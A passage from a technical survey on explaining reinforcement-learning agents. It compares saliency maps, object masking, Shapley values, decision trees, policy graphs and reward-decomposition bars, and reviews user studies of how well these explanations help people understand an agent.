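The formula can be applied to the second layout of the toy game, where the circle stands between the agent and the cross. This example assumes that the agent's scores are the joint Q-values and that each blur hides one object completely. Hiding the circle changes the value of up from −0.1 to 0.9 and the value of down from 0.590 to 0.729, giving a saliency of 0.51. Hiding the cross lowers all four values and gives a saliency of 1.11, so the map would mark the cross as more than twice as important as the circle. But the differences in component values, right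 minus up, were −0.171 for the cross and +1 for the circle, so the agent prefers right to up only because of the circle. The map can't show this because it combines all four actions and removes the signs of the changes by squaring them.

The formula also counts score changes that don't affect how the agent acts. If an object raised all four scores by 0.5, its saliency would be 0.5, about the same as the circle's, even though raising every score equally doesn't change the probability of any action.

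Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. Their saliency maps showed that while the ball approached, blurring the agent's own paddle affected the scores, but blurring the ball hardly did. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works against this particular opponent. From watching it play, they had first thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

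However, their network has a memory, and the method blurs only the current frame. Blurring the ball in one frame has little effect if the network has stored information about it from earlier frames. Low saliency could therefore mean either that the agent does not use the ball or that it can already predict the ball's path. The maps in Delfosse and colleagues' study of Pong, which used different agents, highlighted the ball and both paddles, and those agents failed when the opponent became invisible. In both studies the maps were consistent with a plausible explanation of the agent's behavior, but a further experiment was needed to test it.

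### Masking whole objects

Li, Sycara and Iyer (2017), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found pixel maps too vague to explain why an agent in Ms. Pac-Man turned right. Their object saliency maps paint over one object at a time in the background colour and record the change in the Q-value of an action:

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

w keeps its sign and refers to a single action, unlike the blur score. Li and colleagues call an object "good" if w is positive, because it brings the agent future reward, and "bad" if w is negative. They find the objects by comparing the screen with small template pictures they made by hand for each game. They say each object takes two runs of the network, but the value of the unaltered screen only has to be computed once, so ten objects take 11 runs.

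In the second layout, masking the circle raises the value of down from 0.590 to 0.729, so w is −0.139 and the circle counts as bad. But the circle's component for down is 0, because the agent walks round it and never loses a point to it. Masking measures the effect of the circle's presence, whereas the component value measures the reward the agent expects from the circle. Li and colleagues mix up the two when they describe a bad object.

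The two methods work well together. If an agent has component values, one can mask the circle and see which component changes. Masking it raises the cross's component from 0.590 to 0.729, while the circle's component stays at 0. The explanation is that the circle delays the agent on its way to the cross. One could not learn this by masking the circle and reading only the total value, or by reading the components on the original board alone.

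As when objects are removed from a critic's input, the network may never have evaluated a board without the circle during training. Suppose two networks agree on every board that occurs in the game, but on the masked board one assigns moving down a value of 0.729 and the other assigns it 0.5. The agents play identically, yet masking rates the circle as bad for the first (−0.139) and good for the second (+0.090).

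### Do claims based on saliency hold up?

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 relied on the assumption that the agent was focusing on the bright areas, and 40 also included a proposed explanation. Only three had further evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps from other runs. Some claims were impossible to test. For example, one paper stated that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it's unclear what observation could disprove that.

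Atrey and colleagues then tested the popular claim that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels in the wall of bricks. Saliency maps often highlight the area around a tunnel, which suggests this behaviour, and Greydanus and colleagues had read their own Breakout maps this way. If the agent recognises tunnels in general, the highlighted area should move when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues used a version of the game in which they could set the position of every object, so they could change the game itself and not just the picture. They mirrored the wall from left to right, first alone and then with the ball and paddle. The highlighted area did not reappear around the mirrored tunnel in either case. They recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses and experiments like this one to test them.

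The test rules out only the general claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they appear, and only for the one agent tested. The agent may still have learned to aim at a tunnel on the side where it usually dug one, without ever encountering one on the other side. An agent with pair tables could fail the same test if it had encountered circles on only one side.

Later work has mostly responded by measuring more. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares saliency methods that alter the input. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers have used saliency maps mainly for exploration, and proposes tracking saliency systematically over many frames and stages of training. It cites a 2021 study in which the maps of Atari agents grew more similar to records of where human players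 look as the agents improved. Such measurements depend less on one researcher's impression of one frame. But an agent can be sensitive to the same area that people look at and still use it differently, so the similarity doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Masking can also assign too much credit in total. In the key-and-door example, masking either object lowers the value of opening the door from 1 to 0, so each object gets a credit of 1. The credits add up to 2, more than the action's value of 1.

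Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, avoid this. Let v(C) be the value that a group C achieves, and let n be the number of members in total. The share of member i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(C with i) − v(C) ), summed over all groups C without i

The weights make φᵢ the average change in value when i joins, taken over all the orders in which the members could join one at a time. The key adds 0 if it joins before the door and 1 if it joins after, so its share is 0.5. The door's share is also 0.5.

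*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates Shapley values with a parliament of 100 members, where two parties have 49 seats each and the third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law together but none can alone, so each party has a Shapley value of one third.

Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions:

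- The shares add up to the value of the whole group minus the value of the empty group.
- Members who always add the same amount get the same share.
- A member who never adds anything gets 0.
- If two games are combined with certain weights, each member's shares combine with the same weights.

For down in the second layout, the value is 0.729 with only the cross, 0 with only the circle or with neither, and 0.590 with both. The cross adds 0.729 if it joins first and 0.590 if it joins second, so its share is about 0.66. The circle adds 0 or −0.139, so its share is about −0.07. The three methods therefore give different reasons for preferring right to down, a choice where the true difference in value is 0.14:

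| Method | Credit to the cross | Credit to the circle | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component values | +0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Masking | +0.14 | +0.14 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | +0.07 | +0.07 | 0.14 |

Each row is a correct calculation. The extra reward from going right comes entirely from the cross, so the component values assign all of it to the cross. But the extra reward would disappear if either object were missing, so masking credits each object with the full amount, and Shapley values credit each with half. For the key and the door, if the designer credits the reward to the door, the components are 0 for the key and 1 for the door, while masking gives 1 to each and Shapley values give 0.5 to each. The key's component of 0 would badly mislead someone deciding whether the agent should fetch the key.

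### What counts as an unknown feature

These calculations compare boards with and without an object. Beechey and colleagues instead compare what happens when the agent knows the value of a feature, such as the content of one square, with what happens when it doesn't. A trained policy has no rule for unknown features, so their main solution is to average what the agent does over the states it visits that match the known features, weighted by how often it visits them.

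This limits the calculation to states that occur, but it also makes each object's share depend on how often the agent visits each state. If the agent meets all four combinations of key and door equally often, the average value of opening the door is 0.25 with nothing known, 0.5 with one object known to be present, and 1 with both. Each object's share is then 0.375. If the agent instead always fetches the key before it goes near a door, and has both objects present half the time and neither the other half, the average with nothing known rises to 0.5. The average with one object known to be present rises to 1, because the other must be present too. Each share falls to 0.25, although the rule for opening doors is the same.

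Beechey and colleagues apply Shapley values to three quantities: the probability of an action (behaviour), the reward the agent actually achieves (performance), and the reward that someone would predict from the state (value estimation). Their first example is a self-driving car that meets two road signs, each with an arrow and a distance. It earns −1 per action and 10 for arriving. Both turns at the first junction lead to the goal in the same distance, but at the second junction a wrong turn is costly. The arrow and the distance get equal shares throughout:

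| What the shares explain | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | +0.25 each | +0.25 each |
| Reward achieved | 0 each | +2.5 each |
| Reward predicted | −0.25 each | +0.25 each |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but does not affect its reward. The sign also lowers the prediction, because it shows that the car still has a long way to go.

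The averaging method can also give an unfaithful explanation in this example. One car might follow the arrow and ignore the distance, while another uses both. On this road, an arrow to the right always comes with 10 miles and an arrow to the left with 2 miles, so the two cars behave identically. The averaging method therefore gives the arrow and the distance 0.25 each in both cars, which is wrong for the first car because it doesn't use the distance to decide.

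Beechey and colleagues say their framework has an advantage over saliency maps because it gives consistent results for models with identical outputs. But two cars with identical outputs can compute them differently, and a method that gives both cars the same explanation can't be faithful to both. Beechey and colleagues also discuss an alternative that fills in unknown features independently of the known ones. It gives a share of 0 to any feature that the policy doesn't use, but it requires computing what the car would do at a sign with a right arrow and 2 miles, a combination that never occurs. They leave the choice between the methods to the user, who has to understand the assumption behind the chosen method to interpret the numbers correctly.

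### What the Shapley framework found

Beechey and colleagues explained an agent trained by Q-learning to play Minesweeper on a four-by-four board with two hidden mines. In one position, several numbers on the board gave information about the first mine, and the agent opened the square that would reveal where the second was. In the next position, the number it had uncovered had a high share for both behaviour and performance because it showed where the mines were. For the predicted reward, by contrast, unopened squares had negative shares and opened squares had positive ones, because fewer unopened squares mean less risk.

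In noughts and crosses, the explanation depends on which quantity is being explained. An optimal agent facing an optimal opponent always draws, so the predicted reward is the same in every state the agent visits, and every square gets a share of 0, even when the agent has to block a line at once or lose. The shares for performance correctly identified the opponent's marks. Comparing the Q-values of blocking and not blocking would also reveal the danger, because not blocking leads to a loss. The problem is therefore with explaining the value of a state, not with values in general.

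The researchers warn that a share doesn't show why a feature matters. In Minesweeper, unopened squares with mines had negative shares for performance. A possible explanation is that knowing a square is unopened makes the agent more likely to open it, which is bad if it hides a mine. The researchers checked this by calculating each square's share in the probability of opening that same square, which was positive as expected. An error in their earlier work shows why such checks are necessary. In a 2023 paper on the game Taxi, they accidentally swapped the shares of the taxi's two coordinates and discussed the swapped figures, which seemed to make sense, without noticing the mistake.

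Exact calculation soon becomes impossible as tasks grow. The 16 squares of the Minesweeper board form 65,536 groups, and each requires an average over a game with about 175,000 states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to predict the Shapley values for any state, so most of the computation happens once, during training. The model learns from rough single-sample estimates and can work without a separate model of how the agent acts when features are unknown. This makes larger tasks practical, but the explanation then relies on another approximation.

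### Trees fitted to a trained network

Researchers can also train a decision tree to imitate a network's recorded choices. Saulières lists 34 works that fit a second, interpretable model to an agent's policy, and half of them use decision trees. Another 54 works make the policy interpretable from the start.

VIPER, an imitation method from 2018, gives more weight to states where a mistake does more harm. According to an earlier survey by Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), VIPER measures this harm as the state's value minus the lowest Q-value available there. In the second layout the difference is 0.729 − (−0.1) = 0.829. With only a cross two cells away, it is 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171. Training the tree this way therefore puts more weight on avoiding the circle.

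Like the policy trees of relational reinforcement learning, such a tree gives the conditions for a move but no amounts. One method that Milani and colleagues review fits a tree to the Q-values, which would restore the amounts as totals.

Even a good imitation can differ from the network over a whole game. If a tree copies 98% of moves and its errors are independent, it copies every move of a 50-move game only 36% of the time. It may also do worse in situations absent from the recorded games. Milani and colleagues point out that the explanation then describes the approximate model, not the original policy. Delfosse and colleagues avoided this by letting the tree play in place of the network, but the agent then scores lower if the tree plays worse than the network.

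### Graphs of what the agent does next

A tree explains one move at a time, whereas *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) summarises a whole policy as a graph. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another after the agent's action.

Their program starts with one group per action and then splits groups by yes-or-no features. The importance of a feature within a group is:

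I = (q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀ · p₁)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the average values of states where the feature is false and true, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of those states in the group. Suppose that, among the states where the agent moves right, half have a cross next to the agent and a value of 1, and half have a cross two cells away and a value of 0.9. The feature "the cross is next to the agent" then has an importance of (0.9 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.05. The program ignores the sign, splits the group by the feature with the largest importance, and stops when every importance is below a chosen limit.

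The method needs the policy, its value function and a record of moves. Q-values alone can't reveal an agent's intended outcome, but this result doesn't apply to the method because it also uses recorded moves. However, it still groups states by their values. If one door leads to a cross and another to a star of equal value, the feature that distinguishes them has an importance of 0. The two futures may then share a node, in which case the graph won't show which prize the agent is heading for.

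Topin and Veloso tested the program in an artificial manufacturing game where making one item may require others. With 15 items, the game has 32,768 states. Given records from 10% of the states in which the game continues, the program correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time. Given records from 80% of them, it was correct 98.7% of the time. The graphs stayed small even in games with over a billion states. When chance affected which items the agent lost, predictions of its later actions became steadily less accurate the further ahead they went. The tests used only exactly calculated policies and values, so they don't show how well the method works when a neural network makes errors.

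### Summaries of behaviour

Another approach is to show people selected moments of play. Saulières describes summaries made of short sequences or of critical states, where the choice of action matters most. The gap that VIPER uses could identify critical states. It would rank the second layout of the toy game well above a board with a single cross. These summaries show the agent's real behaviour rather than an imitation that might be inaccurate, but they don't explain why the agent acted as it did. With component values, each selected moment could be shown with the advantages and disadvantages of the chosen move.

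Averaging explanations over the states an agent visits can hide a feature's influence, even if that feature decides every move. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's share in the probability of an action averages exactly 0 over these states, because the shares measure departures from the agent's average behaviour, and these departures cancel out.

### Explanations written by language models

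A language model can turn any of these results into sentences. *TalkToAgent*, the system that rewrites reward functions to return their parts separately, uses language models in five roles. A coordinator chooses a method that suits the user's question, an explainer describes the result, and three others write, check and repair code. The methods include an approximation to Shapley values for neural networks.

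The system also answers questions such as "what if the controller had been more conservative?" It does this by smoothing the agent's recorded actions:

new action = previous new action + α · ( original action − previous new action )

If a pump's voltage jumps from 2 to 4 and stays there, an α of 0.5 changes this to 3, then 3.5, then 3.75. A simulator then shows what would have happened with these voltages. This answers a vague question clearly, but depends on one definition of "conservative". The formula also only adjusts the original voltages, whereas the real agent might have reacted to the changed water levels.

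With GPT-4.1, *TalkToAgent* matched 96.7% of questions to the right method in a test on a single control problem with four water tanks and two pumps. This figure measures only the choice of method. A language model can still misdescribe the output of the right method, as GPT-4 did with the paddle in Luo and colleagues' Pong example. Other systems learn to produce explanations from examples that people wrote while watching an agent. Milani and colleagues warn that plausible explanations with no basis in the agent's decision process can lead people to trust the agent without good reason.

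Component values make such errors easier to catch. If the text claims that the agent went right to avoid the circle, a program can check whether the circle has the largest advantage when right is compared with up. A program can't do this when the text is based only on a screen and the chosen action, because it has no component values to check the claim against.

### Looking inside the network

A probe that predicts an agent's route from the network's internal activity doesn't by itself show that the agent uses that information. In the toy game, the positions of the circle and the cross are in the input, so the probe might compute the best route itself. In their Sokoban study, Bush and colleagues also altered the activity, which usually changed the agent's route as intended. This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a saliency map offers, because the intervention acts on the computation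 that leads to the action and the researchers predicted its result.

Probes and component values give different information about the same move. In the second layout, a probe might reveal that the agent plans to go round the right-hand side of the circle, but not that this plan is worth 0.729 or that stepping onto the circle would bring a penalty of 1, unless researchers trained further probes for those amounts. Researchers also have to think of each concept before they can look for it. However, probing does not require special training for the agent, which keeps its full performance.

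### Costs and requirements compared

Most post-hoc methods do not affect the agent's performance, which is their main practical advantage. Component values require a reward that can be divided into parts, and they explain only the agent that learned them. Training a second agent with components to explain the first would amount to another imitation. However, component values are available at every step without extra runs of the network and do not require artificial screens.

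| Method | Faithfulness | Needed beforehand | Cost | Reach | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component values, joint policy | Part of the agent's own choice | Divided reward, before training | One extra output per component and action | Large tasks, with neural networks | None in Cliffworld |
| Pixel saliency | Sensitivity to altered screens only | Trained network | About 256 runs per frame | Atari games | None |
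| Object masking | Same, but for named objects | Way to find objects | One run per object, plus one | Atari games | None |
| Shapley values | Can credit features the agent ignores | Features and visited states | Doubles with each feature | Small games unless approximated | None |
| Fitted tree | Only if the tree replaces the network | Features and recorded choices | Training a tree | Atari games, given objects | Possible if the tree plays |
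| Policy graph | Approximate | Yes-or-no features, values, recorded moves | Grows with the square of the number of features | A billion states in one artificial game | None |
| Behaviour summary | Real behaviour, no reasons | Recorded play | Low | Large tasks | None |
| Language-model text | At best that of the method it describes | Other methods, often a simulator | Several model calls | One control problem for *TalkToAgent* | None |
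| Probes | Good if interventions confirm them | Concepts and access to the network | Training probes, then interventions | Sokoban | None |

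## Whether the explanations help people understand the agent

A program can check a sentence against component values, but a person has to read the values and make sense of them. Experiments on this measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Prediction is whether people can name the agent's next action, description is whether they can say correctly how it chooses, and satisfaction is whether they like the explanation, trust the agent or feel that they understand it. Someone who has watched the toy game for an hour may predict that the agent will walk round the circle without knowing that the circle carries a one-point penalty. Even a person who knows every reward can't say whether the agent will go round by the left or the right.

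### Reward bars in a strategy game

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested component values on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent that had to attack an object in one of the four quarters of a map. It gained points for harming enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage. The agent had separate component values for damaging and for destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities, six in all.

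One group saw these values as bars for each possible attack. A second group saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw only the game and the score. All participants went through the same 14 decisions. For each one, they predicted which object the agent would attack before seeing its choice and any explanation, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, they wrote descriptions of how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions, giving 25% for each of four basic ideas, such as that the agent maximises its score, with small bonuses for subtler points and small deductions for errors.

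The group that saw both saliency maps and bars described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005), but neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. When the researchers pooled the groups, participants who saw bars did better than those who did not (p = 0.012). The evidence for a benefit from saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

People also noticed different things depending on which explanation they saw. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen the maps.

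Eight people noticed a fault that the researchers call paranoia. All eight had seen the bars, but they were a small minority of those who had. The agent expected large losses from attacking its allies, although under its final policy it seemed to attack them only when it had no other target. It had learned with Sarsa, so its values still reflected the random attacks it made during training. Juozapaitis and colleagues pointed out this weakness, and these eight people, who had no AI training, found a real case of it.

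Predictions did not improve in the same way. Accuracy depended heavily on the situation, no group got better over time, and no explanation helped consistently. In four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without an explanation. In three others, the control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst.

At the fourth decision, 77% predicted the wrong target. Many wrote that they expected the agent to attack an enemy tank because the tank had little health left or threatened an ally, but the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere. Most of those who predicted correctly had seen the bars. At the tenth decision, however, everyone who saw only the bars was wrong. One of them expected the agent to attack the big fort with the lowest health, but the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest. The researchers suggest that these people needed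 the saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered.

At the sixth decision, one participant who saw both explanations reasoned from the agent's health, the difference between friends and enemies, and a supposed preference for healthy enemies, and chose the wrong target. A participant in the control group correctly picked the enemy with the lowest health. People who saw both explanations also took longer at every decision than expected from the separate delays caused by the bars and the maps. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined.

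### Recognising an agent's priorities

Anderson's team included Juozapaitis and Fern, who had helped develop the explanations it tested. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two larger studies by a different team, one with 127 people judging agents on a simulated highway and one with 159 judging agents in Ms. Pac-Man. The team trained several agents with different priorities for each game. For each pair of reward types, such as driving fast and changing lanes, participants said which the agent preferred or whether it was indifferent, which is one part of describing its strategy.

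Each person saw either decisive moments, where the choice of action made a large difference to the expected reward, or moments sampled at random. Half the groups saw them as short videos, and half as still images with reward bars. With either kind of moment, the groups with bars judged the priorities significantly better (p between 0.014 and 0.018 on the highway, and below 0.001 in Ms. Pac-Man). Seeing decisive moments instead of random ones helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only among people without bars.

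Septon and colleagues do not report standardised effect sizes. If the groups were roughly equal in size, the p-values imply a correlation between seeing bars and answering well of a little under 0.3 on the highway and at least 0.35 in Ms. Pac-Man. By the usual conventions these are medium effects. The researchers do give success rates for two difficult comparisons, where the agent's preferences were close:

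| What people saw | Highway: speed over changing lanes | Ms. Pac-Man: blue ghosts over normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments, video | 18% | 12% |
| Decisive moments, video | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments, bars | 44% | 20% |
| Decisive moments, bars | 55% | 31% |

With three possible answers, guessing would be right about 33% of the time, so even the best group in Ms. Pac-Man did no better than chance on this comparison. The bars may have contributed to the mistake, because a component value depends on both how much reward of that type is available and how much the agent gets for each item. A maze has many normal pills and few ghosts, so the bar for pills can be tall even if the agent gets far more for a ghost.

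Part of the overall benefit may also come from the test, which the researchers acknowledge may have suited reward bars too well. In Ms. Pac-Man, they determined the correct answers from the agents' actions and Q-values, and the bars displayed those Q-values. The bars also came with still images while the other groups watched videos, so the studies can't fully separate the effect of the bars from the effect of using still images instead of videos.

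The agents also used the Hybrid Reward Architecture, so the bars showed the values the agents acted on, but these values can suffer from the illusion of control. Asking participants about an agent's priorities wouldn't reveal whether the bars had misled them about how much reward the agent would collect.

### Confidence and accuracy

In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people rated the explanations on a seven-point scale. The groups with bars judged the agents' priorities much better than the group with videos of decisive moments, but the ratings did not reflect this difference. All of these groups gave average ratings between 5.34 and 5.39. In the highway study, the ratings did not differ between any of the groups.

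Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, found a similar gap with 100 participants. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, hunting ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They then asked participants to identify an agent's goal from one explanation at a time. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

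| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected reward for each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the next action almost as well as the video, but identified the goal little better than by guessing. Their confidence about the next action did not indicate whether they were right. They were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers about it, and only about 28% of those 220 were right.

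The expected rewards are predictions that split a value by time. People who saw them scored 34.9%, mostly because half the time they correctly identified the agent that tried to lose a life. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people only needed to notice the sign. They were close to chance on the other three goals. A single number per step, without a label for the kind of reward, seems to have given them too little information.

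### From reward types to objects and relations

These results apply to object-level values when each reward type belongs to a class of objects. Anderson's six reward types covered three groups of objects, and Septon's Ms. Pac-Man types included pills and ghosts. Both studies come close to testing values for object classes, and both found that the values helped people describe the agent. The highway reward types, such as speed, are not objects. Neither study covers objects that matter but bring no reward themselves, such as the key to a door.

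*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing explanations that name objects. The method trains a separate predictor for each source of reward, such as a goal or a flight of stairs, and turns differences between two routes into sentences like "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer". People who read these explanations predicted the agent's actions better than people who saw other standard types of explanation. They also rated the explanations as more understandable, satisfying and useful.

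But the predictors are not component values. Each one learns from the absolute size of its reward, as if the agent would then head straight for that source, even a harmful one. In the second layout of the toy game, with a discount of 0.9, the circle's predictor would give 0.81 for moving right, because the agent could still reach the circle two moves later, whereas the circle's component value for that move is 0. The agent also doesn't use the predictors to choose its actions. The experiment is good evidence that people can use explanations about named sources of reward, but not that they can understand the values behind an action.

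Masking objects has had less success. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested object saliency maps on 40 people. Those given maps predicted Ms. Pac-Man's next move correctly 58.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those given ordinary screenshots, not a significant difference. In one situation, 75% of the screenshot group expected her to go left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected her to continue down towards the pellets. The maps showed how much each object mattered but didn't clearly show what it was, and the map group had no screenshots to compare them with.

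*A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) explains a robot arm's choices by the properties of objects. The arm has to pick up cubes and leave bowls, preferring colours towards the purple end of the rainbow. The agent learns one value for colour and one for shape at every point in the image, and picks the point with the highest sum. It chose correctly 91% of the time, compared with 88% for an agent with a single value. The explanations are charts and sentences, which the researchers describe as easy to understand but did not test on people.

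One of their own examples could easily mislead a reader:

| Object | Colour | Shape | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube (chosen) | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

ChatGPT, which turned these values into text, correctly wrote that the red cube had the higher shape value but that the blue cube's colour outweighed it. Both are cubes, and every cube earns the same reward for shape, so the difference of 0.229 in shape value must have another cause, such as a better chance of gripping the red cube or an error in the learned values. A reader of the explanation would probably conclude instead that the red cube had a better shape.

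There is less evidence about relations. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) gave eight experienced strategy-game players graphs showing how the number of one type of unit affects another, for example how barracks lead to more archers. Players correctly predicted what would happen next in 8 of 8 answers with the graphs, and in 4 of 8 with importance scores for each feature. Even if all 16 answers were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, and the researchers call the study exploratory. One player at first thought that two negative arrows between a pair of unit types were a contradiction, but they represented a trade-off in production. The graphs are also fitted to recorded play, so they can predict well without describing how the agent decides.

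Logical explanations raise a different measurement problem. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 participants get a decision tree and a situation from Ms. Pac-Man, and have to work out which action the tree selects. This measures whether people can follow the tree, which is necessary for understanding it, but someone can follow every branch correctly without being able to say what the agent is trying to do. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people used a logic-based language to ask for examples of an agent's behaviour. They rated the system highly usable, but some had difficulty with constraints and with the notation for relations between agents.

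None of these experiments gave people the values of single objects, the tables that Garnelo and colleagues' agent uses for pairs of object types, or a value tree like those of Puebla and Doumas. Whether people can use such values to explain an action remains untested.

### Whether shorter explanations help

So a faithful table of numbers can still leave its reader with a false belief. Anderson's participants struggled with six bars for each possible attack, and a table for a board with many objects would be longer. The usual reply is that nobody has to read the whole table. Comparing two attacks in that game means reading 12 bars, and a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the advantages needed to outweigh the disadvantages, might include only one or two differences.

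This is plausible, but contrasts don't always make an explanation easier to use. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, asked people to predict an agent's moves in a maze from a decision tree. A complete tree gave an action at every leaf. A contrastive tree gave an action only where the agent departed from a simple rule that participants had memorised, and otherwise referred them to the rule. When the complete tree was the same size or smaller, people generally did better with it, mainly by working faster or finding the task easier. When the contrastive tree was much smaller (four or five leaves instead of nine or ten), there was no significant difference. The effort of applying the rule seems to have offset the benefit of a shorter explanation.

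The result may make both kinds of tree look better than they are, because the researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions twice. It also applies only partly to component values, because a reader comparing right with up can see both actions and doesn't have to remember another policy. The better predictions in Alabdulkarim and colleagues' study support using short contrasts, but the study's short sentences differed from the alternatives in content as well as length.

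People may prefer longer explanations to short ones. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 participants chose between pairs of example explanations and preferred those that covered the agent's strategy and gave ample information. This result is about satisfaction, so it doesn't show that the longer explanations improved understanding.

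Shortening an explanation can also remove information the reader needs. In the second layout, for example, the contrast between right and down leaves out the circle. Researchers could test the effect of this by showing one group all the component values for both moves and another group only the shortest contrast, then removing the circle and asking both groups what the agent would do.
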